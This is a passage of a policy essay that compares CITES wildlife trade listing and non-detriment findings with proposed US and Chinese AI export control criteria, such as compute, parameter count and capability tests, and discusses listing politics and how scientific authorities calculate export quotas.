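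None of this was tested in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally did so 18 months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that nobody ever enforced the rule.

China's draft is broader. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The official notice, Announcement No. 48 by the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), leaves the thresholds to an annex. Many of them appear in an article from the magazine Nanfengchuang by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

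- Core technology for a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions: at least 10^26 operations of computing, at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or a capability ranking in the world's top ten.
- A model of any size is restricted if its developer trained it on what China classes as "important data", and prohibited if the training used "core data".
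- Technology for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, is restricted if it passes one of several performance tests. One is splitting a job into 20 or more subtasks, with 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success on the subtasks. Another is running at least 60 agents together, in no more than twice the time a single agent takes and with 85% consistency. The third is handling at least 200 outside tools, with 90% accuracy in choosing them and 90% success in combining three or more.
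- High-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work are prohibited.

荣 also describes a second route onto the list for agents, which must meet several conditions at once. Some entries instead depend on what the technology is for. The draft prohibits technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI and restricts AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, according to a ministry interview in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The draft also covers the design of AI processors and fast connections for large computing clusters. It exempts technology already in the public domain.

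The ministry's spokesman gave public safety as a reason for the controls, and the entry on malicious code fits that reason. Much of the rest of the list seems meant to protect national assets. 荣 connects the draft to the case of Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta, but Chinese regulators blocked the deal. A model that ranks in the top ten is valuable as well as potentially dangerous, and the ranking test cannot distinguish value from danger.

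Public comments closed on November 15, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December. In the meantime, exporters of the listed technologies must register each deal before it goes ahead, giving the recipient, the destination and the intended use. The ministry says it wants to learn the level of demand. CITES governments have a similar option. The *CITES Amendment Proposal Checklist* recommends considering an Appendix III listing when trade data are lacking. Registration before listing seems worth copying, because it produces evidence without stopping any deals.

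### Compute, size or measured capability

The US and Chinese drafts both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the Chinese draft adds criteria for size and performance. No one seems to have compared how these three criteria would work as triggers for a risk finding, so the comparison below is based on reasoning.

| Listing by | Catches | Misses | Cost of checking | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
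| Training compute | Expensive training runs, even before anyone has tested the model | Cheaper models with the same abilities | Low for the developer; outsiders need its records | Badly, as better methods need less compute for the same result |
| Number of parameters | Very large models | Compact models that perform well | Very low for anyone with the weights | Badly, as designs change |
| Measured capability | The dangerous ability itself, if the test is good | Abilities that testers did not look for or could not bring out | High, and repeated after major changes | Tests of real harm last longer, but rankings and pass marks move |

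Compute and size can give opposite answers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Imagine one with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but it meets the size threshold. Now imagine a model that uses all of its 500 billion parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens. It takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is only a quarter of the listed size.

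The size test can miss a leading model. By 荣's account, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 exceed the threshold of 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the global top ten but falls below the threshold, with 1.6 trillion. The ranking test would cover it if its weights were not already public.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so they are identical in compute and size. They differ in their safeguards, which only testing can assess. Measuring compute or size would therefore not have helped with the central question in June.

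Performance tests look more promising, but China's numbers show how hard they are to write. An agent with a 90% success rate on subtasks would finish a job of 20 subtasks only about 12% of the time, if every subtask has to succeed and the failures are independent. The 90% figure also depends on which subtasks the tester chooses. And an agent that is excellent at booking travel could qualify for the list on tool use alone, while a narrower system that was good only at breaking into computers could be listed only under the separate entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities.

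*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天, points out that training a top model can take tens of thousands of chips, while assessing its risks does not require training it again. The computing needed for testing is therefore affordable, but skilled testers are scarcer, and UK AISI's testers spent days working on Fable 5.

The top-ten test is unusual because it updates automatically. It is also a crude check on foreign availability, since withholding the eleventh-best model gains little if the buyer can get one of the ten better ones. But rank is a poor guide to danger. If twenty models could help someone build a biological weapon, the test would cover only half of them.

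A workable list would probably use compute or size to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which ones need a risk finding before each transfer. The compute or size thresholds would then be guidelines that prompt a closer look, as numerical thresholds are in CITES. Hard limits would encourage developers to stay just below them, for example by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters if the limit were 2 trillion. The list would also need a way to add a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

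Any numbers would need frequent revision. According to 玉渊谭天, the Chinese drafters repeatedly adjusted some of the AI entries over a few months to keep up with the industry, and the ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies promptly. A conference held every three years could not make changes that quickly. The Parties to an AI treaty could vote on the criteria and leave the numbers to a technical committee that met every few months.

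Removal should also be quicker than under CITES, though not automatic. The CITES Parties are slow to delist species because extinction is permanent. Controlling an AI capability becomes pointless once it is freely available, but a government that delists one too early cannot recall copies that have already spread. The burden of proof should therefore stay with whoever wants an entry removed, and the decision should be due within months.

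### Where an AI list would need look-alikes

A one-terabyte file of model weights leaving the country could hold a model of 500 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, which is under the Chinese size limit, or one of 2 trillion parameters compressed to 4 bits each, which is over it. An auditor could tell which by opening the file, unless it is encrypted.

The CITES look-alike rule is meant for this situation. Applied strictly, it would put every large encrypted weights file on the list, including thousands of harmless ones. A narrower version could let developers register a digital fingerprint of each unlisted model, computed from the exact contents of the file. Files with a registered fingerprint could be transferred freely, and other large files would need a permit or an inspection. Any alteration changes the fingerprint, so developers would have to register every new version, but that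 would be much less trouble than getting a permit for each transfer.

Modified copies of a listed model may be just as dangerous as the original. For foreign-made weights, the 2025 US rule also covered any listed model that someone had trained further or compressed. CITES does something similar with hybrids. Ranchers in South Africa cross bontebok with a common relative, and the hybrids are treated the same as pure bontebok. The difficult case for AI is a small model trained to imitate a listed one. It shares none of the original weights, so the US wording might not have covered it, and only a capability test would show how much it had learned.

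Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would need their own rule. For online access, a list could include Mythos 5 and exempt Fable 5 through an annotation, as long as testers were satisfied with the safeguards. The exemption would make no sense if the weights were sent abroad, because Fable 5's classifiers are separate systems that anyone who received the underlying model could leave out.

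## When listing decisions depart from the science

The CITES criteria set out which evidence should count, but no court checks whether governments vote accordingly. Critics have long called the lists political. Conservationists complain that countries with a trade to protect block listings that the evidence supports, while hunters, fishing companies and some countries where the animals live complain that campaign groups push through listings without enough evidence.

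### The eel vote in Samarkand

The European eel has been on CITES Appendix II since 2009. An FAO expert panel had backed that listing, according to Sampson's *FAO Backs Trade Controls To Save Sawfish, Eels*. In November 2025 the European Union, Honduras and Panama proposed adding every other eel in the genus *Anguilla*. The EU argued that traffickers mislabel European eels or mix them with unlisted species, according to the Sustainable Eel Group's *Accelerating the Eel's recovery*. Traffickers also switch species. *Eels uncertain impacts of proposed CITES listings* reports that trafficking of the American eel increased after the European eel was listed.

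The proposal was based on the claims that Japanese and American eels had declined enough to qualify and that the other eels look too much like listed ones to leave out. The FAO panel advised against it, and the CITES Secretariat agreed that neither species had declined enough. But according to Shinjirō Koizumi, then Japan's fisheries minister, in AgNavigator's *Eels on edge* (2025), the Secretariat also found that the unlisted eels qualified as look-alikes of the European eel. Miguel Clavero, a Spanish researcher quoted by EBD-CSIC, thought the proposal too weak because, in his view, at least four eel species belong on Appendix I.

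Japan relies on eels imported from China, Taiwan and South Korea. Its written objection was more than 100 pages long, according to eNCA's *Wildlife trade body rejects new eel protections*, and African governments objected to the paperwork a listing would bring. China, the United States and Canada also opposed the listing, Robin des Bois reports. Just before the vote, Japan's delegate cited FAO and the Secretariat on the lack of a decline and concluded that "the basic foundation of this proposal has already been lost", as quoted in AgNavigator's *‘Not supported by science’* (2025). He did not mention the look-alike finding in that statement.

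Japan asked for a secret ballot, and the proposal failed by 35 votes to 100, with 8 abstentions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 27 November 2025*. Abstentions don't count towards the two-thirds majority, so the proposal needed 90 of the 135 votes. The EU votes as a bloc, with one vote for each of its 27 members. If it cast all 27 in favour, only eight other Parties supported the proposal.

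Japan had a trade to protect, but the FAO panel and half of the Secretariat's advice also supported its position. The eel vote is therefore weak evidence that commercial interests overrode the science. The remaining dispute was over whether customs officers can tell eel species apart, which has little to do with the state of eel populations. Opponents of the listing pointed to rapid DNA tests, and a laboratory at the conference identified eel sushi bought in Samarkand as American eel. Other delegates worried that developing countries would not have access to the technology.

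### When the scientists disagree

Another secret ballot that day moved the oceanic whitetip shark to Appendix I. Norway's scientists and the FAO panel had disagreed about the shark, so both sides could quote scientists. Japan and China called the move unscientific, and unnecessary because the shark already had strong protection.

The FAO panel assessed eleven proposals for commercially fished species and supported only one, for a sea cucumber called the golden sandfish (FAO, 2025). The Parties adopted that proposal. They also followed the panel in rejecting the proposals for the eels and for another group of sea cucumbers (50 votes for, 76 against, 9 abstentions). But they overruled it on the whitetip. They also moved the whale shark and all manta and devil rays to Appendix I, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025), and the Congressional Research Service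 lists guitarfish among the species that gained protection. The Parties therefore went against at least four of the panel's ten negative verdicts, each time choosing more protection than the panel thought justified.

Some of this gap comes from different readings of the rules. The FAO panel applies the numerical guidelines on decline to both tests for Appendix II, but others do not. The CITES Animals Committee looked into the disagreement in 2012 and said it could not recommend one approach over another.

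The panel also recalculates the figures in the proposals. One proposal put the school shark's decline at a median of 88% over three generations, or 79 years. When the panel used only the last ten years of data, it found no evidence of a continuing global decline. The proposal on manta and devil rays calculated declines of 85–99% using catches from a Peruvian fishery from the peak year to 2014, the lowest year. Extending the data to 2016 would give a 76% increase for one of the species by the same method. That estimate is also unreliable, but it shows how much the result depended on the choice of end year.

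Proposals are advocacy, so someone needs to check them. The FAO panel is an imperfect checker. It complains that its schedule leaves little time to consult national experts or use the latest data, and the Japanese government helped pay for its 2025 meeting. Nothing suggests that the money affected the panel's verdicts, but it looks bad when the same government later quotes the panel in debate.

### Ivory and tuna

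In 1989 the Parties to CITES put the African elephant on Appendix I, which banned the international ivory trade. The United States and other mostly Western countries had proposed the ban, with support from environmental groups, after a system of ivory quotas failed. Several southern African countries objected that their own elephants were not threatened and that ivory paid for managing the elephants' habitat. Gehring and Ruffing (2008), in *When Arguments Prevail Over Power*, describe the decision as the climax of a crisis in which unhappy governments looked into leaving CITES and founding a rival organisation. In 1992 Zimbabwe demanded new listing criteria and a veto for countries where a species lives. The Parties did not grant the veto but agreed to write new criteria, which they adopted in 1994.

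Both sides may have had the facts right. Elephants can be in serious trouble across a continent while doing well in a few countries, and the two sides disagreed about whether the continental or the national situation should decide the listing. The Parties later gave the southern countries part of what they wanted. The elephants of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe are now on Appendix II, and the Parties allowed one-off sales of stockpiled ivory to Japan in 1999 and to Japan and China in 2008.

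Poaching then got much worse. Scanlon, the treaty's Secretary-General at the time, reports in *CITES at Its Best* that poachers killed an estimated 17,000 elephants at monitored African sites in 2011, and probably more than 25,000 across the continent. Researchers still dispute whether the 2008 sale contributed by reviving demand. In Samarkand, the Parties voted down proposals to sell confiscated ivory.

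Gaffney and Evensen blame the hard line against ivory at the 2016 conference partly on the growing presence and influence of conservation groups from rich countries. But after such a surge in poaching, a government could oppose ivory sales on the evidence, without pressure from campaigners. The critics' stronger point is that countries without elephants can vote for a ban at no cost to themselves, while those with elephants lose income from ivory sales.

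The Atlantic bluefin tuna is the usual example of the opposite complaint. In 2010 Monaco proposed banning international trade in it, but the Parties rejected the ban after Japan, the largest buyer, campaigned against it. New Lines Magazine's *The Politics of Wildlife Protection* still cites Japan's lobbying as an example of how intense the pressure can get.

### Do arguments beat power?

Gehring and Ruffing think that the CITES procedure usually leads governments to decide on the strength of the arguments, despite their selfish interests, because it splits up the work. Governments write the criteria without knowing which species will come up later, so they have little reason to skew them. The Secretariat, which has no trade to protect, then weighs the evidence on each species and recommends a decision. Most voting governments have no stake in that species but want CITES to work, so they tend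 to back the better-argued side.

They test this on three disputes. In 2004 several governments proposed listing the humphead wrasse, a reef fish sold as a luxury food in Asia. Twenty-four independent underwater studies had found rapid declines in the western Pacific. Indonesia had said the fish was not endangered in its waters, but changed its mind after seeing new information, and the Parties listed the species by consensus.

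The 2002 listing of big-leaf mahogany was a harder case. The wood sold for about $1,700 a cubic metre, and the three major producers, Brazil, Peru and Bolivia, fought the listing. Bolivia said its mahogany was not threatened, although it had told a working group a month earlier that illegal logging had caused a "rapid and drastic decrease". The listing passed with two votes to spare.

In 2004, there was little evidence on whether the great white shark qualified for listing. The FAO panel could neither confirm nor rule out that it did, and the Secretariat wrote only that the species "may meet the criteria". The Parties listed it anyway, but four countries then exempted themselves from the listing.

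| Proposal | Advice | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-leaf mahogany, 2002 | Secretariat in favour | 68 | 30 | 14 | 69% | Listed |
| Great white shark, 2004 | Secretariat cautiously in favour, FAO panel undecided | 87 | 34 | 9 | 72% | Listed |
| Oceanic whitetip, 2025 | Norway in favour, FAO panel against | 110 | 22 | 6 | 83% | Moved to Appendix I |
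| Sea cucumbers (*Actinopyga*), 2025 | Secretariat and FAO panel against | 50 | 76 | 9 | 40% | Rejected |
| Eels, 2025 | FAO panel against, Secretariat split | 35 | 100 | 8 | 26% | Rejected |

The two rejections in 2025 fit the theory reasonably well. Perishable News, a trade outlet, reports that the Secretariat had advised against the sea cucumber proposal, and the Parties rejected it. But Gehring and Ruffing chose three cases that all ended in a listing. They don't examine the outcome conservationists complain about, in which traders block a listing that the evidence supports.

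Secret ballots are also a problem for the theory. Governments voted in secret on mahogany, both sharks and the eels. Governments may follow the evidence partly because others would notice if they did not, and a secret ballot removes some of that pressure. But it also lets a small country vote against a large trading partner without fear of retaliation.

### Too few listings, or too many

In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Eyal Frank and David Wilcove studied 958 species that the Red List, the main scientific inventory of extinction risk, had classed as vulnerable or worse between 1994 and 2013, at least partly because of international trade. They checked when, if ever, each species got CITES protection. Faunalytics' *Threatened Species Often Wait Years For Legal Protection* summarises the study's design.

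About 28% of the species studied had no CITES protection, and another 36% already had it before their Red List entry, according to The Independent's *Hundreds of endangered animals at risk of extinction*. UChicago News' *Hundreds of species at risk due to slow policy process* reports that 62% either waited up to 19 years for protection or were still waiting after as many as 24. Subtracting the 28% without protection leaves roughly a third that got it late. The most threatened species fared no better. The researchers proposed that a Red List entry lead almost automatically to a proposal for CITES listing.

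Challender, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Don't overlook CITES criteria*, replied that the Red List and CITES use different criteria. A species can be close to extinction and in trade without trade being a major threat to it, in which case it may not belong on the CITES lists. Several of these critics worked for IUCN, which runs the Red List, and one for the CITES Secretariat, so they knew both systems firsthand. Wilcove and Frank (2019), in *Criteria for CITES species protection*, accepted that the criteria differ but stood by their proposal. They answered that CITES would still apply its own criteria, and that the automatic step would only make sure nobody overlooked a Red List assessment.

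The critics are right that the 28% is not a count of wrongly excluded species. Nobody in the exchange says how many of the roughly 270 would pass the CITES test. The study also doesn't show why listing is delayed. Lobbying may explain some of the delay, but only governments can propose a listing, and an obscure species may have no government willing to write the proposal. Still, if even half of the unlisted species qualified, more than a hundred would be missing from the CITES lists. The delay probably matters, because a 2023 economics paper cited by New Lines Magazine suggests that populations of listed animals grew by around 66% in the 20 years after listing.

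There are totals but no comparable study for the opposite complaint, that CITES lists too many species. Everson (2026), in *An Endangered Treaty*, contrasts about 800 listed species in 1975 with more than 41,000 now. Everson, a consultant who once co-led the US delegation, was speaking to a hunting organisation's legal course. She argues that organised campaign groups push CITES beyond its original purpose of controlling trade that threatens species. The length of the list does not prove this, because much of the growth comes from adding whole groups at once, including most orchids and cacti, and the treaty is designed to include look-alike species.

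Her figures on workload are more convincing. Over a decade, the number of conference decisions that gave the Secretariat work rose from 61 to 120, while the number of posts funded by member countries' regular contributions fell from 26 to 21. A listing that does little for a species still takes staff time that could go to a species that needs it.

### Opting out

A country that loses a vote can opt out of the listing by entering a reservation within 90 days. Japan, Iceland, Norway and Palau did so for the great white shark.

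A reservation lets a country trade a listed species without CITES papers only if its trading partner has also opted out. Norway and Japan have both done so for great white sharks, so neither government has to ask for papers when Norway sells shark products to Japan, but Australia would still have to if the products were sold there. Iceland has been able to sell fin whale meat to Japan because both countries have reservations for that species.

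The number of reservations a country holds doesn't show how much they matter. The United Kingdom had the most in May 2025, with 97, but all were for Appendix III species and most applied only to some of its territories. Iceland had 23 and Norway 11, all for marine species, and these protect an actual trade. Gehring and Ruffing note that even powerful countries usually accept a listing they voted against. For example, three large producers opposed the listing of mahogany, but no country entered a reservation on it.

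### The same pressures on an AI list

No international body has voted on a list of dangerous AI items, so any account of how the politics would change rests on reasoning. The biggest difference is that nearly all advanced AI comes from a few states, and a treaty could not work by outvoting them. Brazil, Peru and Bolivia complied after losing the mahogany vote, but the United States or China could enter a reservation after losing a vote. Import controls would offer little protection, because a government that wanted the chips or models could opt out as well. The main AI powers would therefore have something close to the veto that Zimbabwe sought and did not get.

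AI powers might sometimes vote for controls on their own exports. Nicaragua, the fourth-largest mahogany exporter, co-sponsored the listing, partly because existing controls did not cover every producing country. An AI power that already restricts its own companies would have a similar reason to want the same rules for its rival.

Governments could also corrupt the criteria by presenting the rules they prefer as science. Under CITES, nobody writing a rule about population decline can know which of thousands of species it will cover. But there are only a few dozen leading AI models and a handful of chip designers, so every negotiator would know which companies a threshold would restrict. A tight rule on chips would mostly restrict American firms, while one on published model weights would affect Chinese developers more.

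Bloc voting would probably matter less than it does in CITES, because outvoting a major producer would achieve little. A shortage of neutral members, who in Gehring and Ruffing's account keep CITES decisions close to the science, would be a more serious problem. Most countries have no mahogany or eel trade, so they can judge those listings on the evidence. But almost every country wants AI, and many depend on one of the two leading powers for it or for their security.

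The main producers might therefore have to bargain, each accepting controls on something it sells in return for controls on something its rival sells. CITES listings are rarely packaged this way, because each one burdens a few countries. Such a deal would be less scientific than a CITES vote at its best, but the two powers would be more likely to keep it. Scientists could still insist that everything in the package meets a published test for danger.

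A government that wants to look tough would be tempted to support symbolic entries, such as a capability that no company exports or a model that anyone can already download, because they would not hurt its own industry. Each entry would still need findings, which would take up the time of scarce skilled testers. Governments could also use a list to punish a particular firm, which is how EFF saw the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Requiring each entry to describe a technical property and never name a company would help a little, but a drafter could still write a description that fits only one product.

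Delay would be far more damaging for AI than it is for wildlife. A government that misses the deadline for CITES proposals by one day waits 150 days for that conference and about three years for the next. If the Parties then allow 18 months before the listing takes effect, as they did for five shark species in 2013, almost five years will have passed. By then, an AI model could be obsolete, or its weights could have spread around the world.

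Frank and Wilcove's near-automatic route would suit AI better than it suits wildlife. Challender and colleagues objected that the Red List was not designed for CITES listing decisions. For AI, governments could avoid this problem by designing the tests and the listing criteria together. A test result above an agreed level would put the item on the agenda within weeks, without a government having to sponsor it, and members would have to accept the listing or publish their reasons for refusing. They could still refuse for political reasons, but they could not do so by keeping the item off the agenda.

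## How CITES authorities make a non-detriment finding

Once the Parties have listed a species, trade in it depends on a finding by scientists in the exporting country. The treaty states the test for that finding in one sentence but doesn't say how to apply it, and decades of workshops and guidance have only partly supplied a method.

### The legal tests

Exports of both Appendix I and Appendix II species need a non-detriment finding from the exporting country's Scientific Authority.

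For Appendix I species, Article III also requires an import permit, which the importing country must grant before the exporting country can issue its export permit. The importing country's Scientific Authority must first advise that the import is "for purposes which are not detrimental to the survival of the species involved", and be satisfied that whoever receives a live animal or plant can look after it. The importing country's Management Authority must be satisfied that the specimen will not be used for primarily commercial purposes. The exporting country's Scientific Authority assesses the export itself, while the importing country's assesses the purposes of the import, and governments have argued since 1973 about what that difference in wording means.

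Article IV also requires the exporting country's Scientific Authority to keep monitoring both the permits granted and the actual exports of Appendix II species. If trade threatens to push a species below the level at which it can fill its role in its ecosystems, or close to the level at which it would qualify for Appendix I, the Scientific Authority must advise the Management Authority to limit permits. A tree species that survived for centuries in a few reserves would still fall short of this standard if loggers had removed it from most of the forests where birds eat its fruit.

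Scientists rarely have the evidence to apply this higher standard directly. When they lack it, *Module 1* of CITES's current guidance for Scientific Authorities allows the authority to assume that a species is still playing its ecological role if a viable population lives across much of its range and the harvest is sustainable. Mexico's scientists reasoned this way about pumas.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

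The Parties set out general, expressly non-binding principles in CITES's *Resolution Conf. 16.7 (Rev. CoP17)*, which they adopted in 2013 and amended in 2016. More detailed advice fills 16 modules, on subjects ranging from birds to timber. More than 150 people from 42 Parties and 25 observer organisations worked on the drafts in Nairobi in December 2023, according to CITES's *Non-detriment findings* (2024). The modules are also non-binding, and authorities that already use other methods may continue to do so.

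There are good reasons for methods to vary. At an earlier workshop in Cancún in 2008, 103 participants from 33 countries discussed 60 case studies and warned against rushing into a single template. CITES's *International Expert Workshop on Non-detriment Findings* (2009) gives some of their reasons. Collecting a plant's seeds usually does much less harm than taking the whole plant. Fisheries and forestry have long-standing management methods that a Scientific Authority can adapt, but most other wildlife trades do not.

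The 2025 conference in Samarkand left the resolution unchanged. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the conference adopted a plan to collect feedback on the guidance. Under CITES's *Non-detriment findings* (2025), the Secretariat may also recommend amendments to the resolution, but only to create a regular procedure for updating the guidance. The scientific committees will report to the next conference, so any such change would come in 2028 at the earliest.

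### From data to a conclusion

The resolution's principles cover eight kinds of evidence: the species' biology, its range, its population size and trend, threats, harvests and deaths from all causes, management, monitoring, and conservation status. The scientists can draw on published research, field surveys, trade records, market investigations, outside experts, and the knowledge of local and indigenous people. They may not need to do new fieldwork.

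The authorities' main task is to compare everything people take from the wild, legally or illegally, with how much the species can lose without declining. Exports may be a small part of the total, as when villagers eat most of the harvest, but they could still be enough to push the population into decline.

The Parties recommend that the amount of data should depend on how vulnerable the species is. CITES's *Module 13* contains a form for quickly clearing low-risk trade:

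| Criterion | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual harvest | Low | Medium | High or unknown |
| Area of distribution | Large | Medium | Small or unknown |
| Life history | Fast | Medium | Slow or unknown |

A species can get one more point if it is threatened or its status is unknown, and another if illegal trade is known to occur but its scale is unknown. If the total is below five, the authority can conclude that the trade is not detrimental. Otherwise it should do a comprehensive assessment.

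The lowest possible total is three, so only species with three or four points pass. A widespread, fast-breeding frog with a medium harvest would score four. If it were also threatened, it would score five and need the longer assessment. A single "unknown" in the table also leads to the longer assessment, even if the species has the lowest possible score on everything else.

This is a sensible way to deal with ignorance, but it leaves a loophole because each authority decides for itself where "low" ends and "medium" begins. Two countries could both fill in the form correctly and still give the same harvest different scores.

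CITES's *Comprehensive Assessment* begins with practical questions about the quantity, origin and purpose of the exports. The scientists then record their evidence and judgement on five risk factors, such as range and population trend, and on four factors to do with the harvest, the trade and how well they are managed. They consider wider effects on the ecosystem in detail only in high-risk or complex cases. The assessment sets no threshold for passing, so the scientists decide how to weigh all this.

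### Uncertainty and conditions

The CITES guidance distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A risk is something scientists can anticipate and put a rough probability on, such as flooding in the wet season. Uncertainty covers surprises, such as a new disease whose spread and death rate nobody yet knows. Managers can prepare for a risk but may only be able to respond to a surprise after it happens.

Authorities deal with both mainly by attaching conditions, which most, if not all, findings have. An authority might set a quota, a minimum size or a closed season, or restrict how people harvest. Collectors of *Prunus africana*, an African medicinal tree, may have to take only two quarters of the bark around a trunk. An authority can also set a trigger point, such as 60% of an agreed population baseline, below which managers limit or suspend the harvest.

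Authorities combine conditions with monitoring. A finding is a prediction about how a population will respond to harvesting, and scientists should revise it if the population responds differently. This approach, called adaptive management, lets trade begin before the evidence is complete. It works only if someone keeps counting the animals and the harvest is small enough that an early mistake does no lasting damage.

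Like the ginseng finding, many US findings cover more than one shipment. According to a US official writing in IUCN guidance for Scientific Authorities that predates the current resolution, the United States was issuing more than 5,000 CITES permits a year, and its scientists wrote "general advices" to cover low-risk cases, such as common animals bred in captivity or tissue samples sent by research institutions they knew well. For bobcats and river otters, which are listed because they look like other listed species, the finding depended on controlling trade in those other species.

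The Parties only encourage authorities to keep written records of their reasoning and to send these records to the Secretariat for publication "where they exist". The draft of CITES's *Module 2* confirms that authorities have no duty to publish a finding.

### A worked quota

A scoring form can show which species need care, but the scientists need a calculation to work out how many animals a country can safely export. The numbers in this example are invented.

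Suppose a country's best estimate is that it has 10,000 lizards of a listed species, with 8,000 as a cautious minimum. Under ideal conditions the population could grow by 10% a year. A simple rule, which biologists call potential biological removal, limits the number of animals that people can take:

minimum population × half the maximum growth rate × caution factor

8,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 200 animals a year

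Using the minimum population guards against overcounting. The growth rate is halved because crowding slows growth. In the simplest model, a population yields its largest sustainable harvest at half the size its habitat can support, and at that size it grows at half its maximum rate. The caution factor of 0.5 then halves that yield in case the other numbers are wrong.

The export quota has to be smaller than 200 because that limit covers every animal that people remove. If local hunters take 70 lizards a year, poachers 50 and road traffic 20, only 60 are left for export. The Scientific Authority can make one finding for a quota of 60, and the permit office can then approve shipments up to that total without asking the scientists each time. Under the draft module, the authority should review the quota every year.

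Now suppose the survey was poor. The best estimate is still 10,000, but the cautious minimum is only 5,000:

5,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 125 animals a year

People already remove 140, so the quota is zero and the finding is negative. The lizards may be doing just as well as before, but the scientists know less about them. This gives traders a reason to help pay for a better survey, which the guidance also mentions as an advantage of cautious quotas. The calculation is just as sensitive to poaching, which is usually the hardest number to estimate. Even with the better survey, the export quota would fall to zero if 110 animals were poached instead of 50.

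It is unclear whether Scientific Authorities use this exact rule in their findings. Mexico's biodiversity commission, CONABIO, uses similar reasoning in its flowchart *NDF Zero Step*. The flowchart uses population size and life history to estimate how much surplus the population can produce, then sets a harvest rate that accounts for threats and other factors. The resulting finding can be positive, negative or conditional.

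Most findings probably don't involve a national export quota. *A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES* (Challender, ’t Sas-Rolfes and colleagues, 2025) reports that countries use such quotas for only about 200 species. Appendix II alone covers more than 39,000. For many species, nobody has a population count to put into the formula. The US ginseng scientists set a minimum age instead.

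### When the evidence is missing

The treaty doesn't allow authorities to issue a permit without a finding. But it doesn't specify how much evidence a finding needs, so whether they refuse permits by default depends in practice on what scientists do when they have little evidence.

The official told IUCN that in the US, the Management Authority cannot issue a permit if the scientists have too little information to make the finding. The applicant can supply more information or appeal.

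The Cancún experts were more flexible. They thought that for most species in trade, an authority knows at least roughly where the species lives, how fast it reproduces, its basic life history, how it is harvested and what the trade records show. That is enough for a tentative finding. With so little information, the authority should be more cautious and will be much more likely to refuse. It could still allow a small harvest of a resilient species if somebody does at least minimal monitoring.

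The current CITES guidance is even more accommodating. It acknowledges that authorities make most findings with limited or low-quality data, and presents conditions as a way to reach a positive finding anyway. It also warns that if trade is stopped, strong demand may move to the black market.

There seems to be no systematic comparison of countries' practices. The US official wrote that in many countries the Management Authority either doesn't consult the scientists or ignores their opinion. In such a country the treaty's strict default has little effect, because the office that wants to issue the permit can issue it.

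Even a conscientious authority can nearly always add a condition instead of refusing. That is reasonable if the condition reduces the danger and somebody checks that it is met, but without checks a conditional finding is in effect an approval. The problem would be worse for AI because there is almost always little evidence about a newly released model. A law requiring a risk finding would need to state what officials must do when the tests are inconclusive and when there are no tests.

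### How good the findings are

Nobody appears to have counted how many permits lack a proper finding. The best public number is a count of published findings. The CITES website held 67 in late 2023, along with 63 case studies and 31 pieces of guidance, according to *NDFs in International Wildlife Trade* (Higuero, 2023). Higuero, the CITES Secretary-General, pointed out that birds are heavily traded but had only one published finding.

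Sixty-seven findings is a small number for a treaty that covers more than 40,000 species, but many of those species are hardly traded, and authorities may have made thousands more findings without sending them to the CITES Secretariat in Geneva. The US official wrote that every American permit file contained one. Authorities can have good reasons to keep a finding secret, such as hiding the location of a rare plant from collectors, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking it. The Cancún experts favoured publication wherever possible because it would expose findings to peer review.

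Other evidence on the quality of non-detriment findings is indirect. Challender and colleagues report that countries vary considerably in how they implement CITES resolutions. In 2023, 25 countries had national laws that generally failed to meet the treaty's minimum requirements, which include provisions for designating a Scientific Authority. The researchers also found few clear cases in which CITES had protected a species from overexploitation over a long period. They blame both poor implementation and the treaty's design, so this record reflects more than the quality of the findings.

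The CITES guidance uses American ginseng, a well-documented example of good practice, to show how conditions work. The five-year minimum age is one of several protections. Bans and restrictions on digging on state and federal land leave some plants undisturbed, and closed seasons give plants time to produce seed. The finding is good in the sense that its reasoning is public and others can test it, but only surveys can show whether wild ginseng is withstanding the harvest.

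Bad findings are much harder to document. The US official wrote that in some countries the scientists who advise and the officials who issue permits are the same people, but named no country. Critics also cannot examine a finding that an authority never wrote down. If the trade in a species looks worrying, the Review of Significant Trade, a CITES compliance process, can lead to requests for an explanation.

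### Too strict, or not strict enough?

Hunting groups and some exporting countries complain that importers apply the test too strictly. The dispute is sharpest over hunting trophies from Appendix I species, for which both the exporting and importing countries must give scientific advice.

Conservation Force's *The Spirit of the Convention* (2024) makes the hunters' case that only the exporting country should assess the state of the population, and that the importing country should ask only whether the import is for commercial purposes. Its best evidence is the record of the 1973 negotiations. The United States proposed that importing countries make their own finding of non-detriment and allow only imports that would help restore the species. Britain objected that the exporting country was better placed to judge. Japan, Italy, France, Australia and Austria supported Britain, and the conference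 accepted British wording about the "purposes" of the import. The United States tried again in 1981 to limit approvals to imports that would benefit the species, but withdrew that proposal too.

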